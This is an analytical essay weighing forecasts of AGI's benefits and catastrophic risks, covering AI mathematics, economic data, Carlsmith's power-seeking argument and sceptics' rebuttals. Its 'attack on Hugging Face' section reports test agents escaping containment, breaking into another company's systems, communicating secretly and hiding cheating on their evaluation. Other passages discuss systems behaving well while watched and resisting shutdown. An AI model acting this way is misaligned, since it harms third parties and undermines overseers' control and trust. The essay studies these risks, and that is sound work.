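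The larger objection is that Acemoglu mostly counts savings on work that people already do. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* criticises him for dismissing AI's effect on research, which could double productivity growth even without AGI. This criticism is fair if his estimate is read as a forecast of everything AI will do, but the estimate is more plausible as a forecast of how the chatbots of 2024 would affect existing jobs. It doesn't test the case for AGI, because he assumes that AGI won't arrive within the ten years.

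### The proofs of autumn 2026

Mathematics provides the best evidence so far that AI can do very difficult thinking. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations for moving fluids. The result covers a version of the problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Klainerman says the work took as many as 10,000 agents and many millions of dollars' worth of computing. On October 6, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated manuscripts with claimed advances in many areas of mathematics.

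The most impressive result is Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he announced on November 20. A week earlier, forecasters still expected a solution in about 2035, according to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Zvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Alpoge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof relies on a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpoge found a possible substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. He says Claude "far outpaced" him towards the end, and that he is not yet an expert in the parts it worked out.

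He published the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for checking mathematics. A small program called a kernel confirms that each step follows from the ones before. Code that passes this check might still prove a slightly different statement or depend on a hidden assumption. Two independent tools confirmed that the statement matched the standard version of the hypothesis, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On November 21, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib, its main mathematics library, certified the proof as correct.

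They used several proof checkers, some written in different programming languages, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A bug in one would be unlikely to appear in the others. Four days later, a team at Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof to about 76,000 lines. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo and Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked the work independently and found no errors.

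The proof is almost certainly correct, but people don't yet understand it. Rubinstein's written account was 265 pages long and still had gaps. Two other versions run to more than 1,000 pages each, but AI wrote much of both and nobody has fully reviewed them independently, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided by early December whether to pay. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years.

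Klainerman, writing before the November announcement, argued that proofs like these don't show that AI can invent new theories. He contrasts two 19th-century mathematicians: Niels Abel, who proved that no general formula of a certain kind can solve equations of the fifth degree, and Évariste Galois, who explained why and transformed algebra by doing so. It's too early to tell whether the result announced in November is more like Abel's or Galois's. Rubinstein's analysis found surprising links between prime numbers and other parts of mathematics, which is at least a sign that people will learn from the result.

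The bigger problem for the case that AGI would be beneficial is that most of the limits on Amodei's list, especially the wait for experiments, don't apply to mathematics. The proof also has no immediate practical use, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. It is strong evidence that skilled thought is becoming plentiful, but it doesn't show much about how soon that will produce a cure for Alzheimer's.

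### Biology and the economy so far

AI has already helped biologists. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, earned two of its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But AlphaFold is a narrow tool, and claims that a general system has made a discovery by itself are harder to judge.

A case from 2025 shows why. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years working out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Before publishing their answer, they asked Google's AI co-scientist, a system that generates and compares hypotheses, the same question. Within two days, its top suggestion matched their answer, that the DNA borrows tails from different viruses. New Scientist then pointed out that the team had published an important part of the answer in 2023 and that the system had access to that paper.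 Penadés replied that the pieces had been published separately and that the system had put them together.

Combining known facts is valuable, and Amodei says biologists failed to do this with CRISPR for 25 years. But the system had a head start, and it only suggested a hypothesis. The people who did the experiments deserve the credit for showing that the hypothesis was right.

Effects on output and jobs have been much harder to find than impressive demonstrations. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that seemed likely to be affected by chatbots. By the end of 2024, users reported saving about 3% of their working time, but chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or hours.

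In August 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported an early sign of harm to young workers in the United States. They found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other jobs since late 2022, while older workers in the same occupations were largely unaffected. The researchers allowed for problems that affected a whole firm, but their finding doesn't prove that AI was the cause. Both studies cover systems much weaker than the agents of 2026.

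Newer figures mostly measure activity. Zvi reports that purchases by AI agents grew 80-fold in three months in late 2026, but from such a small base that they had no noticeable effect on the overall economy. He also mentions a programmer, Eli Tyre, who spent 70 hours on software that an AI model estimated would previously have taken at least 7,000. Even if that estimate is right, the software adds little to the economy unless people want to use it. Large gains may still come, since businesses need time to reorganise around a new technology, but they haven't yet shown up in the studies of pay and employment.

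### Who would get the benefits?

Amodei is less confident about distributing the benefits than about AI's ability to invent things. He guesses that about half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. This is plausible for some diseases. For example, a single-dose malaria vaccine would be much easier to distribute than repeated treatment.

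In his "dream scenario", developing countries grow by 20% a year, twice as fast as the most successful East Asian economies in the late 20th century. Average income in sub-Saharan Africa is about $2,000, so ten years of such growth would raise it to about $12,400, close to China's level today. Half of that growth would have to come from better economic decisions, which would require governments to take an AI's advice. The East Asian countries also grew by selling goods made by low-paid workers, whom factories run by robots don't need.

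Within rich countries, large gains could leave most people worse off. Acemoglu predicts that AI will widen the gap between capital and labour income. If output rose tenfold while labour's share of income fell from 57% to 5%, then for every $100 the economy produces today, it would produce $1,000, but workers would get $50 instead of $57.

The bottlenecks that slow growth also protect wages. As long as people have to do the last 10% of a job, AI makes their work more valuable, and Amodei expects this to keep nearly everyone employed for a while. New kinds of work could help too, as they did after earlier waves of automation. But growth would become explosive only if machines did the last 10% as well, and employers would then need people least.

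Governments could make up the difference through taxes. If output rose tenfold, a 10% tax would raise as much money as the whole economy produces today. Amodei expects citizens of democracies to demand treatments that greatly improve their lives, and he expects their governments to be able to provide them. But he sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour democracy. Workers whom no employer needs could also no longer pressure a government by going on strike.

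## What is the case that AGI would be catastrophic?

An AI system clever enough to cure Alzheimer's disease would also be clever enough to do great harm, either in pursuit of its own goals or on someone's orders. There are four main routes to catastrophe:

- People lose control of AI systems whose goals differ from theirs.
- Someone deliberately uses AI to kill or injure huge numbers of people.
- A few people use AI to seize power and keep it.
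- People gradually hand over so much to AI that they can't take it back.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divides the dangers in much the same way but treats the last two as one group. The four are worth separating because they need different remedies. For example, a perfectly obedient AI system would prevent the first but could make the third easier.

### How people could lose control

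Loss of control has the most detailed argument behind it, and the argument starts with how companies train AI. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, so a model may learn to pursue something that merely went along with high scores. Catastrophe would then take four steps:

1. A company trains a system whose goals differ from the ones it intended.
2. The system plans to gain money, computers and freedom from interference, because these help with almost any goal.
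3. It behaves well while people can still correct it, so tests don't reveal the problem.
4. It becomes too capable for people to stop, or many systems like it do so together.

The second step doesn't require malice. A system with the goal of maximising a company's profits can earn more with extra computers and nothing if someone switches it off, so it has reason to seek the computers and resist shutdown. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't try to stop the cleanup.

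More intelligence wouldn't necessarily give an AGI better goals. If someone built an AI system to lose at chess, making it more intelligent would make it better at losing rather than make it try to win.

People often support the argument by pointing out that humans decide the fate of chimpanzees because humans are cleverer. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Chimpanzees also had no influence over how humans evolved, whereas people can shape the AI systems they build.

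### Carlsmith's 5%

Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, split the argument into six premises about the years up to 2070. He estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
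| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some of them seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He gave the third premise only 40%, partly because he thought training a system hard against visible power-seeking might greatly reduce it, and because he expected tests to catch many problems before release. He also doubted the fifth, because $1 trillion in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far short of losing control of the world, and governments might act after a disaster on that scale.

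Carlsmith warned readers not to rely heavily on these numbers. When he tried low and high figures for each premise, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

The first premise looks much more likely to be true now than it did in 2021, since AI systems already plan long tasks, break into computers and prove famous theorems. But even if it were certain, the other five figures would give a combined probability of only about 8%.

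### Does splitting the argument make the risk look too small?

Splitting the argument into more premises tends to lower the estimated probability of catastrophe, even when the extra premises add no real doubt, because people hesitate to call anything more than 90% likely. Three premises at 80% each give 51%, while six give 26%. People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true when they judge the next one. In a world where AI has already caused $1 trillion of damage, alignment is probably hard and governments have probably responded badly, which makes the next step more likely. Finally, a catastrophe could happen in a way that doesn't fit the premises. Carlsmith acknowledged all three problems and thought the last might add a percentage point or two.

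Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks the bias is much more serious. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argues that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right, so a list of the steps to survival would make survival look unlikely. Carlsmith replied that people might survive even if some of those steps failed, for example because alignment turned out to be easy.

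Carlsmith also wrote a three-premise version: the systems become possible, aligned systems are much harder to build than ones that look attractive to use, and misaligned systems then cause an existential catastrophe. He gave these premises probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. Soares gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%.

Carlsmith and Soares disagree about how hard alignment is and what happens when it fails. The number of steps can't explain most of the gap between their estimates, because both men used the same three. Timing doesn't explain it either. If both were certain that such systems would be possible by 2070, Carlsmith would put the risk at 7% and Soares at 90%.

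### Yudkowsky and Soares

Soares went further in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where he and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that extinction is the default result of building superintelligence with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes the book as extending this to "anything remotely like current techniques".

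People who expect a catastrophe argue that AI will surpass the human level, and that engineers can't inspect what a system is planning because companies grow neural networks through training instead of designing them. In their view, the system will end up with goals that nobody chose. If those goals don't include human welfare, it will have no reason to leave people what they need to live. It would also easily win any conflict with people, because it would be better than them at every skill that matters.

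Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, point out that companies still can't reliably prevent their models from cheating on tasks, lying to users or giving forbidden answers to people who word a request cleverly. They doubt that companies struggling with these problems will solve much harder ones in time. People might not survive a superintelligent system's first failure, so they might have no chance to learn from it.

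Another argument compares training with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but it produced people who use contraception. Carlsmith doubts that this tells us much about AI, because a company can watch for unwanted goals and try to correct them, which evolution couldn't do. The company may still do this badly.

A review in Lawfare concludes that the book leaves three questions unsettled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would defeat humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The last question matters because smaller disasters could teach people what to fix. Soares doubts that they would help much, because he expects few systems to be able to cause trillions of dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone.

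Critics most want details on the second question. In a CNN report that Scripps News carried in September 2026, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute notes that nuclear weapons facilities are cut off from the public internet. Soares answers that the AI he fears wouldn't need existing nuclear weapons, because it could develop something more advanced from almost nothing.

Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says scientific claims have to be falsifiable, or they come to resemble religious ones. This is a strong objection to Soares's answer, because if a superintelligence can always think of something, no obstacle can count against the prediction. The earlier steps in the argument are easier to test, since researchers can check whether training removes cheating and whether agents stay within their limits.

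Klainerman, who doubts that AI will soon improve itself without people's help, compares that prospect to chemists' attempts to make a living cell from ordinary chemicals. After 70 years, chemists can make many of the parts but can't get them to sustain one another. This is a better objection to predictions of a sudden leap to superintelligence than to Carlsmith's argument, which doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement.

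### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) reports that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. METR investigated and concluded in August that the agents mostly seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack.

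Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, discussed the attack in three lectures in Toronto in November. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano and Wiblin (2026) say that the agents took over the computers running their own evaluation. Events followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover, they say, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and did not try to take over completely.

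Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* says that the agents violated instructions, communicated secretly and covered up their cheating, but it finds little evidence that they acted of their own volition. Their behavior still fits the loss-of-control argument, which requires a system to pursue a goal in ways its developer has forbidden but doesn't require it to have consciousness or free will.

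The attack is therefore good evidence that training can produce agents with unintended goals, and that some will break rules and gain access to other computers to pursue them. Because this was a hacking test, it is weaker evidence about what agents would do in ordinary work, such as preparing a tax return. The attack also did far less than $1 trillion in damage, and people regained control.

Christiano worries that a similar incident with a much more capable model could be hard to recover from. Zvi (2026) lists some milder endings in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. The agents might get their score and lose interest, decide the risks were too high, or be caught before the damage was irreversible.

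Developers have not yet fixed the underlying problem. Another OpenAI agent escaped in September, after the company tightened its controls. Christiano says that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

This makes Carlsmith's 40% for his third premise look rather low. Raising it to 70% and treating the first premise as certain would bring his overall estimate to about 14%. The events of 2026 provide much less evidence about his fifth premise, that misaligned systems could go on to disempower everyone. The 2026 International AI Safety Report said deployed systems were not capable of taking control of humanity, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

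### Hinton, Bengio and Christiano

In December 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, estimated a 10–20% chance that AI would cause human extinction within 30 years, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde* (2026). In April 2025, he gave the same range for AI eventually taking control, an outcome people might survive, according to CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*.

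By September 2026 Hinton thought that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". His 2024 figure was about as high but covered a period three times as long. International Business Times also quotes him as saying that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, chairs the International AI Safety Report. Scher and colleagues report that in 2023 he gave a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic", a broader category than extinction. In March 2026 he told Canada's House of Commons that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon", and said deploying them would be unacceptable. He worries most about systems that act by themselves instead of just answering questions.

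Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. That month, he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years at 15%, La Nouvelle Tribune reports. Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns* quotes him as saying that "most people could die" if it happened.

In his November lectures he discussed takeover, in which AI systems would decide what happens on Earth and a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as someone trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, but he hoped the real figure was much lower because he didn't expect them to go that fast. He also told Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than 1%, which fits poorly with 15% over three years unless he had become more worried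 since September.

Christiano had two recent reasons to worry: AI had become much better at research in mathematics and computer science, and new reports from Anthropic and METR were consistent with a rough doubling in the speed of AI progress over six to 12 months. As recently as September, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling. Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* reports Christiano's view that fully automated AI research could bring more algorithmic progress in six months than the field has made in nearly a decade. But he also calls AI research "messier" than mathematics and more limited by computing power, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

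Hinton and Bengio also signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that people could build it safely and controllably, along with strong public support. Tens of thousands of others signed too. Company leaders could sign the 2023 extinction statement without changing their companies' work, but the proposed ban would require them to stop developing superintelligence. The 2025 statement didn't specify how to measure a consensus.

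Scher and colleagues propose a treaty, led by the United States and China, to enforce such a ban. It would prohibit training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model. They admit that the political will for the treaty doesn't exist.

### Deliberate misuse

In the misuse route, someone wants to cause mass death and the AI system does what he wants. It supplies expertise he would otherwise need from a team of specialists. He obtains the materials, makes a weapon and uses it before anyone can stop him. Grey and Segerie think a single motivated person with AI might eventually do what now takes many experts and a lot of money. An engineered virus is the usual example because it could keep spreading after its release.

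Eric Xing, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, thinks people underestimate the practical work. He compares it to building a Lego model without instructions, where one misplaced piece can make the whole thing collapse. He says developing drugs would be easy if a good design were enough. He also points out that information about chemical weapons is already public, but laws and controls on materials have kept the weapons rare.

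Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that many scientists already ask AI which experiments to run. He imagines a much smarter system tricking one of them into making a virus. In that scenario, an AI beyond human control would use the same methods as a person misusing AI. Xing's objection is a strong response to the idea that a design alone is dangerous. It would be weaker if AI could also guide people through practical problems, though they would still have to get past controls on materials.

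Killing every person is much harder than killing millions. Some people live in very remote places, and others would isolate themselves as soon as they heard of an outbreak. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive misuse, even if it led to an unprecedented catastrophe.

### Seizure of power by a few people

A dictator needs soldiers to obey him, officials to carry out his policies and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these groups can bring him down by refusing. If AI could do their jobs, a small group that controlled the best systems could take over a government without many people's consent. It could then use AI to watch everyone and break up any opposition before it grew. Grey and Segerie count a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential catastrophe, even if most people survive.

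This route becomes more plausible if companies solve alignment, since the group would need AI systems that reliably obeyed it. The group would also need a large lead, because several companies and governments with equally capable AI could resist one another. Employees might also expose a plot before it succeeded. But a lead might grow quickly if AI sped up AI research, and someone could steal a model instead of building one. Christiano thinks AI companies' security is too weak to rule out such a theft.

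Protecting against one danger can increase another. Giving everyone powerful AI would make it harder for a few people to dominate the rest, but easier for any one person to make a weapon. Restricting the best models to a handful of trusted organisations would have the opposite effect.

### Gradual loss of influence

People could also lose control gradually, without a coup or a weapon, even if AI systems follow instructions. If one company let AI make more of its decisions because AI is faster and cheaper, its competitors would have to do the same or go out of business. Governments could come to rely on AI for advice and on AI companies for tax revenue. Citizens would then have less influence, because nobody would need their work. They may also lose the skills needed to regain control, a loss Grey and Segerie call enfeeblement.

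Some of this may already be starting in AI research. Christiano expects that people will soon find large parts of the field extremely hard to follow and will have to rely on AI to check other AI. He adds that anyone who refuses to use AI will face risks if competitors keep using it.

One objection is that people could notice the danger and stop handing decisions to AI, since the process would be slow and voters could demand that certain decisions stay with people. Societies have also delegated work to machines for centuries without losing control of them, but those machines didn't make decisions across the whole economy. A country that insisted on slower human decisions might also fall behind its rivals. The best time to set limits would be early, but they might be hard to justify then because the harm would still be small and the savings obvious.

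Carlsmith thinks that sharing power with AI might eventually be right for humanity, as long as people choose it knowingly. If people lose influence gradually, they might agree to every step without ever choosing the outcome.

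## Why do some experts reject both forecasts?

The forecasts of radical benefit and of catastrophe both assume that companies will soon build AI that matches or exceeds people, and that it will then change the world quickly. Some critics expect even very capable AI to spread slowly, as electricity did. Others doubt that today's methods can produce general intelligence at all. A third group thinks talk of AGI mainly helps the companies that sell AI. Some critics hold more than one of these views, including Yann LeCun, who holds the last two.

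### AI as a normal technology

Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known argument for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool, and that people can stay in control of it without "drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs". Their examples of normal technologies include major ones such as electricity and the internet.

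They separate three processes that run at different speeds:

- Invention produces new methods, such as large language models.
- Innovation turns those methods into applications that people can use.
- Adoption begins when a person or business decides to use an application. Diffusion, its spread through the economy, requires people to change how they work.

Invention can be very fast, but applications take longer when mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved by learning from their own driving, but this took over two decades because safety limited how much they could drive at each stage. Much of what people in organisations know has never been written down, so developers may have to repeat this process in each industry.

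Diffusion is slower still. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric one gained little. The large gains came when owners rearranged their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the diffusion of AI to take decades too.

These experts find some support in the 2021 predictions of Daniel Kokotajlo, who disagrees with them and later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. His predictions covered the years to 2026. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say he got its social effects mostly wrong, which he has conceded.

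Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to loss of control. They expect organisations to try AI on unimportant jobs before trusting it with important ones. If a robot stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch them quickly, its owner would switch it off long before anyone put a similar system in charge of a factory. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero.

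The attack on Hugging Face poses a problem for this argument. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their 2025 guide that risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed", but OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face's computers. They could answer that better security would have stopped the agents and that people did regain control, but the damage still started during the testing they rely on to catch bad behaviour.

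### Resilience or restriction?

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They oppose most attempts at nonproliferation, or limiting who can build or obtain powerful AI. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so they would rather improve email filters and browsers than try to build a model that nobody can misuse.

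They gave more reasons in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and rivals can match the best models within months. Governments would therefore have to keep tightening their controls, perhaps until they decided which research people could publish. Restrictions could also keep useful tools from people who defend computer systems. Software that finds security flaws far faster than any person can has been freely available for years, and it is now one of their main tools.

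That essay was a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts that AI will change jobs slowly but thinks its dangers justify extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to reorganise, that early computer worms did billions of dollars of damage, and that the US government is bad at the kind of coordination that resilience requires.

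Resilience works best when a society can learn from its first failure, but a society that loses control of a much more capable system may not get that chance. A few months' delay could also be valuable if hospitals and power companies used it to fix their weaknesses. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that short delays before a release could help defenders.

### The thesis in late 2026

Narayanan restated the thesis in a July talk to machine learning researchers, published in AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He now says it holds "unless and until" there is a sudden break with the past, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. But he doesn't think self-improvement would automatically produce humanlike AI, a transformed economy or superintelligence. Even if an AI system designed a better successor, for example, curing cancer would still require clinical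 trials.

He even agrees that AGI exists in one sense, because today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades without improving. But he thinks no laboratory breakthrough would put everyone out of work, because the remaining obstacles are outside the laboratory.

In September Narayanan responded to Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads. He predicted that even if AI did every task people could specify, people would still do the hard-to-define work between tasks. He pointed out that AI already writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet the benefit to their customers is unclear. But he also suggested regulating recursive self-improvement with no human involvement. Such a rule would restrict how companies develop AI as well as how people use it, which is a significant change of emphasis.

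The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* gives the most direct reply. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and to become so capable that arguments about what it can't do no longer matter. If they are right, the history of electricity is a poor guide to AI, because electricity could not improve itself.

There is some new evidence for this. METR found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* reports METR's guess that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Sceptics object that Anthropic redacted much of the data and that its spending on computing has grown even faster than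 its models' abilities. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but companies also use a lot of computing power for experiments.

The finding doesn't refute Narayanan, because he expects self-improvement to work on well-specified tasks. He would find it much harder to explain a similar acceleration in work that nobody can easily check.

### LeCun on prediction, planning and the physical world

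LeCun argued in 2023 that a model which writes one token at a time is bound to go wrong in long answers. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is:

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 1% per token, a 1,000-token answer would be correct about once in 23,000 attempts. LeCun also argued that these models can't really plan, since they spend a fixed amount of computation on each token instead of imagining the results of several actions and choosing the best. He thought text leaves out much of what people know about the physical world, because it is too obvious to write down. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table.

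That last prediction had failed by the following year, when language models were answering such questions correctly. Blaise Agüera y Arcas offers an explanation in his interview with Musser. He calls language "AGI-complete", because predicting text well requires a lot of knowledge about the world.

LeCun's formula has also been unreliable. It treats each mistake as independent and permanent, but models trained with reinforcement learning often detect a mistake and backtrack. Programs such as Lean's proof checker catch other mistakes. GPT-6 Astra's success at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 counts against his claim about planning.

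He could reply that reinforcement learning, tools and outside checkers have made these systems different from the models he criticised. This is partly true, but it doesn't defend the claim that the companies are taking the wrong approach, because those additions are part of their approach.

LeCun's criticism is stronger on physical skill and learning from experience. The games and proofs of 2026 didn't require a model to handle physical objects, whereas a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. Astra also doesn't retain what it learns after a session ends. LeCun may be right that fixing these weaknesses requires a different design, but AMI Labs hasn't yet shown that world models will fix them.

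The computer scientist Cal Newport is more dismissive. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) writes of superintelligence, "We have no idea how to create such machines." He thinks it would take many new technical ideas, and he calls recursive self-improvement a trope that futurists have repeated since the 1960s. But an old idea can still come true, and AI agents were already doing some AI research when he wrote this. His stronger point is that nobody has shown that recursive self-improvement would lead to superintelligence.

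### Marcus on reliability

Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training data and fail unpredictably on others. He doubts that more data and computing power will fix this, and wants to combine networks with systems that follow explicit rules. The title of his March 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, was badly wrong as a forecast of what the technology could do.

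Later that year Marcus proposed several tests of AGI. One was to turn arbitrary mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer could verify. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis suggests that AI is close to passing this test, although one proof, however long, doesn't show that it can convert every proof. Marcus can claim some credit, because Lean is a rule-based system of the kind he wanted to combine with neural networks.

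Narayanan's point about reliability has lasted better. An agent that scores 70% on a test might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, in which case a business could safely use it for those. Or it might fail at any task 30% of the time, in which case it would complete the same task five times in a row only 17% of the time. He says none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between these two cases.

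His team therefore measured whether agents were consistent, handled small changes, detected their own failures and avoided failures that were hard to undo. The agents used models that three leading companies had released over about two years. In that time accuracy rose sharply, but AI as Normal Technology reports that reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

This is good evidence for Marcus's description of today's AI, though the team presented it before Astra was released. OpenAI's agents now complete more research tasks alone than they did in March, but still fewer than half. It is too early to say that reliability can't improve without a new kind of system.

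Narayanan himself doubts the models' creativity. He points out that a person can sleep on a problem and come back with a better way to think about it, which today's models can't do. In July he thought they were nowhere near making the surprising connections between fields that lead to great discoveries. The Riemann proof makes that view harder to defend, but the connection that started the proof came from Levent Alpöge, not Claude.

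### Who gains from talk of AGI?

According to *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025), technology leaders promote a story in which "God-like" superintelligence is inevitable and only they can keep people safe from it. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate, because those who promise wonders and those who predict doom both advertise "the technology's awesome power". It quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to how news coverage decides who counts as an expert. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* adds that if AI seems unstoppable, questions about its cost can sound like resistance to progress.

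In securities filings, companies have presented AGI to investors as an opportunity far more often than as a risk. This fits the critics' view that promises of AGI are marketing, but it doesn't explain why companies would also warn of extinction.

Some critics think these warnings draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, discrimination, inequality and mass surveillance matter far more than a machine takeover. But the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found little sign of distraction in their 2025 experiments with more than 10,000 people. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about it without making them less worried about immediate harms. Politicians have limited time, however, so they might still neglect one kind of risk for the other.

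Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford University, thinks companies may already have built something like AGI but calls extinction by AI "a made-up risk". In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, an interview with Mounk, he blames science fiction for the fear and compares it to worrying that aliens will land tomorrow. The comparison is weak because companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on building AI.

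Fear could also produce rules that protect the largest companies. A trillion-dollar company can afford licences and audits more easily than a start-up can, and a ban on publishing model weights would hurt businesses that rely on free models. TVW, a public affairs broadcaster, quotes LeCun as saying that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because people will get nearly all their information through AI. A few companies could then influence what billions of people read and believe.

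LeCun proposes publishing models openly so that many groups can adapt them. He has an interest in this approach, since he worked at Meta while it promoted open models and then founded a competitor to the leading laboratories. Nobody can recall an open model if it turns out to be dangerous. But he has identified a real drawback of restricting AI to a few trusted companies. How much regulation favours the leading companies depends on the rule. Requiring every developer to hold a licence would protect them, while limiting only the most capable models would give smaller companies time to catch up.

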